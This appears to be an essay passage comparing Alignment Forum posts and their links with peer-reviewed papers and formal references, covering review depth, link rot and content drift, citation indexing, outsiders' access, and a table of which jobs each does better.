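The Alignment Forum's founders hoped that people would find mistakes sooner through discussion. When they launched the site in 2018, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or conference, but they now thought a forum could provide much faster and more comprehensive peer review.

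According to the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 FAQ, authors can publish immediately, many readers can rate the work, and anyone can share it with a link. The team also wanted one place where newcomers could learn the field, and hoped the site would become its "archive and library".

The founders were clearly right about speed, but it is harder to say whether forum review is more comprehensive. By 2021 the forum had roughly 9,000 comments on 2,000 posts, or about 4.5 per post, compared with 2.5 reviews per paper at the ODYSSEY conference. But a comment can be a single line of thanks, and popular posts get far more comments than others. Reviewers have usually agreed to read the whole paper, whether or not it interests them.

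*The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, an earlier proposal, argued that deep feedback was hard to get on the Alignment Forum or arXiv, and that reviewers at big AI conferences probably wouldn't focus on the questions alignment researchers care about. Some readers doubted that a journal would do better. One commenter, who had published several physics papers, said the only useful thing a reviewer had ever done was point out a typo. Another had written for specialist journals and found informal feedback on AI safety ideas more useful.

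The proposal's author mostly agreed if "informal feedback" meant private comments on a draft, but not if it meant comments on the forum. The distinction matters because private comments don't help later readers.

*Against EA community received wisdom* makes a broader case for peer review. Many communities have tried to design institutions for finding the truth together, and peer review has spread to almost every academic discipline. Governments also rely on it when they can. This is a good reason to doubt that a new website will easily do better, but it doesn't show that reviewers are thorough. Universities and governments need some way to decide which work to trust, and peer review could help with that even if it misses many errors.

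### Whether the source is still there

Links often break. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which 38% of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. The Internet Archive estimates that its Wayback Machine, which keeps copies of web pages, has rescued about 15% of the dead pages in Pew's study. Columbia Journalism Review published an analysis of links from *New York Times* articles to specific pages on other sites. Readers could no longer open 6% of the links from 2018, 43% of those from 2008 and 72% of those from 1998.

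Papers have the same problem when they cite ordinary web pages. *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) examined 3.5 million articles from 1997 to 2012, which contained over a million links to web pages other than journal articles. It checked whether each link still worked and whether a web archive had a copy from around the time of the citation. About one in five articles had "reference rot", meaning readers could no longer get back to the web material they cited. Among articles that cited any such pages, the share was seven in ten.

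Part of this is "content drift", where the address still works but the page has changed. In an article for LSE, members of the same project reported that 75% of the web content cited in papers from 2012 had changed by August 2015. Some of those changes were presumably trivial, but a reader can't tell without an older copy.

Newer links work more often. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) found problems with about 15% of the links to data and methods in papers from 2011, but fewer than 5% of those in papers from 2021. Some of the newer links will presumably fail as they age.

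References to journal articles are much safer, because many have DOIs and the text rarely changes after publication. But a DOI doesn't preserve the article. *404*, a repost of a *Nature* news item, describes a study by Martin Eve of Birkbeck, University of London. He examined more than seven million digital publications and found that more than a quarter weren't properly archived.

University libraries run many of the repositories where researchers deposit papers and data, and these can disappear too. In *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, Macgregor and Davidson (2026) classified over 20% of European repositories as dead. About 12,000 scholarly works refer to material that is no longer at the address they give. Some repositories had moved without redirecting their old links, so the material might still exist.

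A link between two forum posts is probably less likely to break than a typical web link, because both pages are on the same site and its operators have kept posts from 2009 online. Copies also exist elsewhere, including the public one from May 2026. But the site depends on a single nonprofit that has to keep raising money. Nobody seems to have measured how many links in alignment posts are dead. Links to personal blogs or shared documents may break as often as links anywhere else.

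Editing is a bigger concern for links within the forum, as with Turner's reward essay. A journal normally leaves the original article unchanged and publishes any correction separately.

The research group behind the *LSE* article has proposed a solution called Robust Links. A writer who cites a page saves a copy of it and adds information to the link so that readers can open either the current page or the saved one. This would suit forum posts, because readers want the latest correction but sometimes need to see the version a critic was responding to.

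### Counts and outside readers

Anyone can see a post's pingbacks, but scholarly indexes don't include them. Google Scholar has listed some Alignment Forum and EA Forum posts, and has sometimes gotten EA Forum titles wrong, so a search there could easily miss citations of a post.

Formal citation counts are more complete for papers, but a paper's count can rise because of its flaws. A Retraction Watch reader noticed that the *Lancet* audit had cited one of the papers in which it found invented references. According to the reader, nobody had cited that paper before.

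Another advantage of references is that people outside the forums are familiar with them. A student writing about AI alignment and law once asked LessWrong users how to justify citing the site in a dissertation. Someone answered that it depended on the post, since some are like unreviewed papers and others are more like news. The student cited LessWrong as a blog because the reference software had that option. A professor could follow this reference, but might reasonably give the source less weight than a journal article.

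An outsider who can find a post may still not want to join the discussion. *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement* records a dispute over how the site had treated academics, including those behind a formal model of how a machine could learn what a person wants. One participant described a researcher who saw no value in engaging there and apparently never considered alignment problems again. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the Alignment Forum, asked for a link so that people could form their own impressions. The participant didn't want to identify the researcher, and without a link other readers can't check the story or Habryka's guess that it was largely misrepresentative.

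### Which jobs links do well

Most of these comparisons depend on how people use links and references, so the judgments below are about current practice.

| Job | Forum links compared with references | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a source | Worse for careers, perhaps as good otherwise | Academic measures leave links out, but many references are perfunctory too |
| Checking a claim | Better | The source is one click away |
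| Finding earlier work | Worse | Nobody requires authors to survey it |
| Finding later work | Better within the forum, worse outside it | Pingbacks appear on the page but miss most papers |
| Carrying corrections | Better for the post itself, about as well for work that relied on it | Authors can fix a post, but not the posts that built on it |
| Lasting over time | Worse | Posts can change, and one organization runs the site |
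| Supporting counts | Worse | Scholarly indexes don't include pingbacks |
| Reaching outsiders | Worse | Academics know how to find and judge papers |

Forum authors could improve some of this without writing a paper. A paragraph on earlier work would help readers find it, and a link to a saved copy would show them the version the author had read. Authors can't do much about citation counts or academic credit on their own, because those depend on what indexes record and what universities value.
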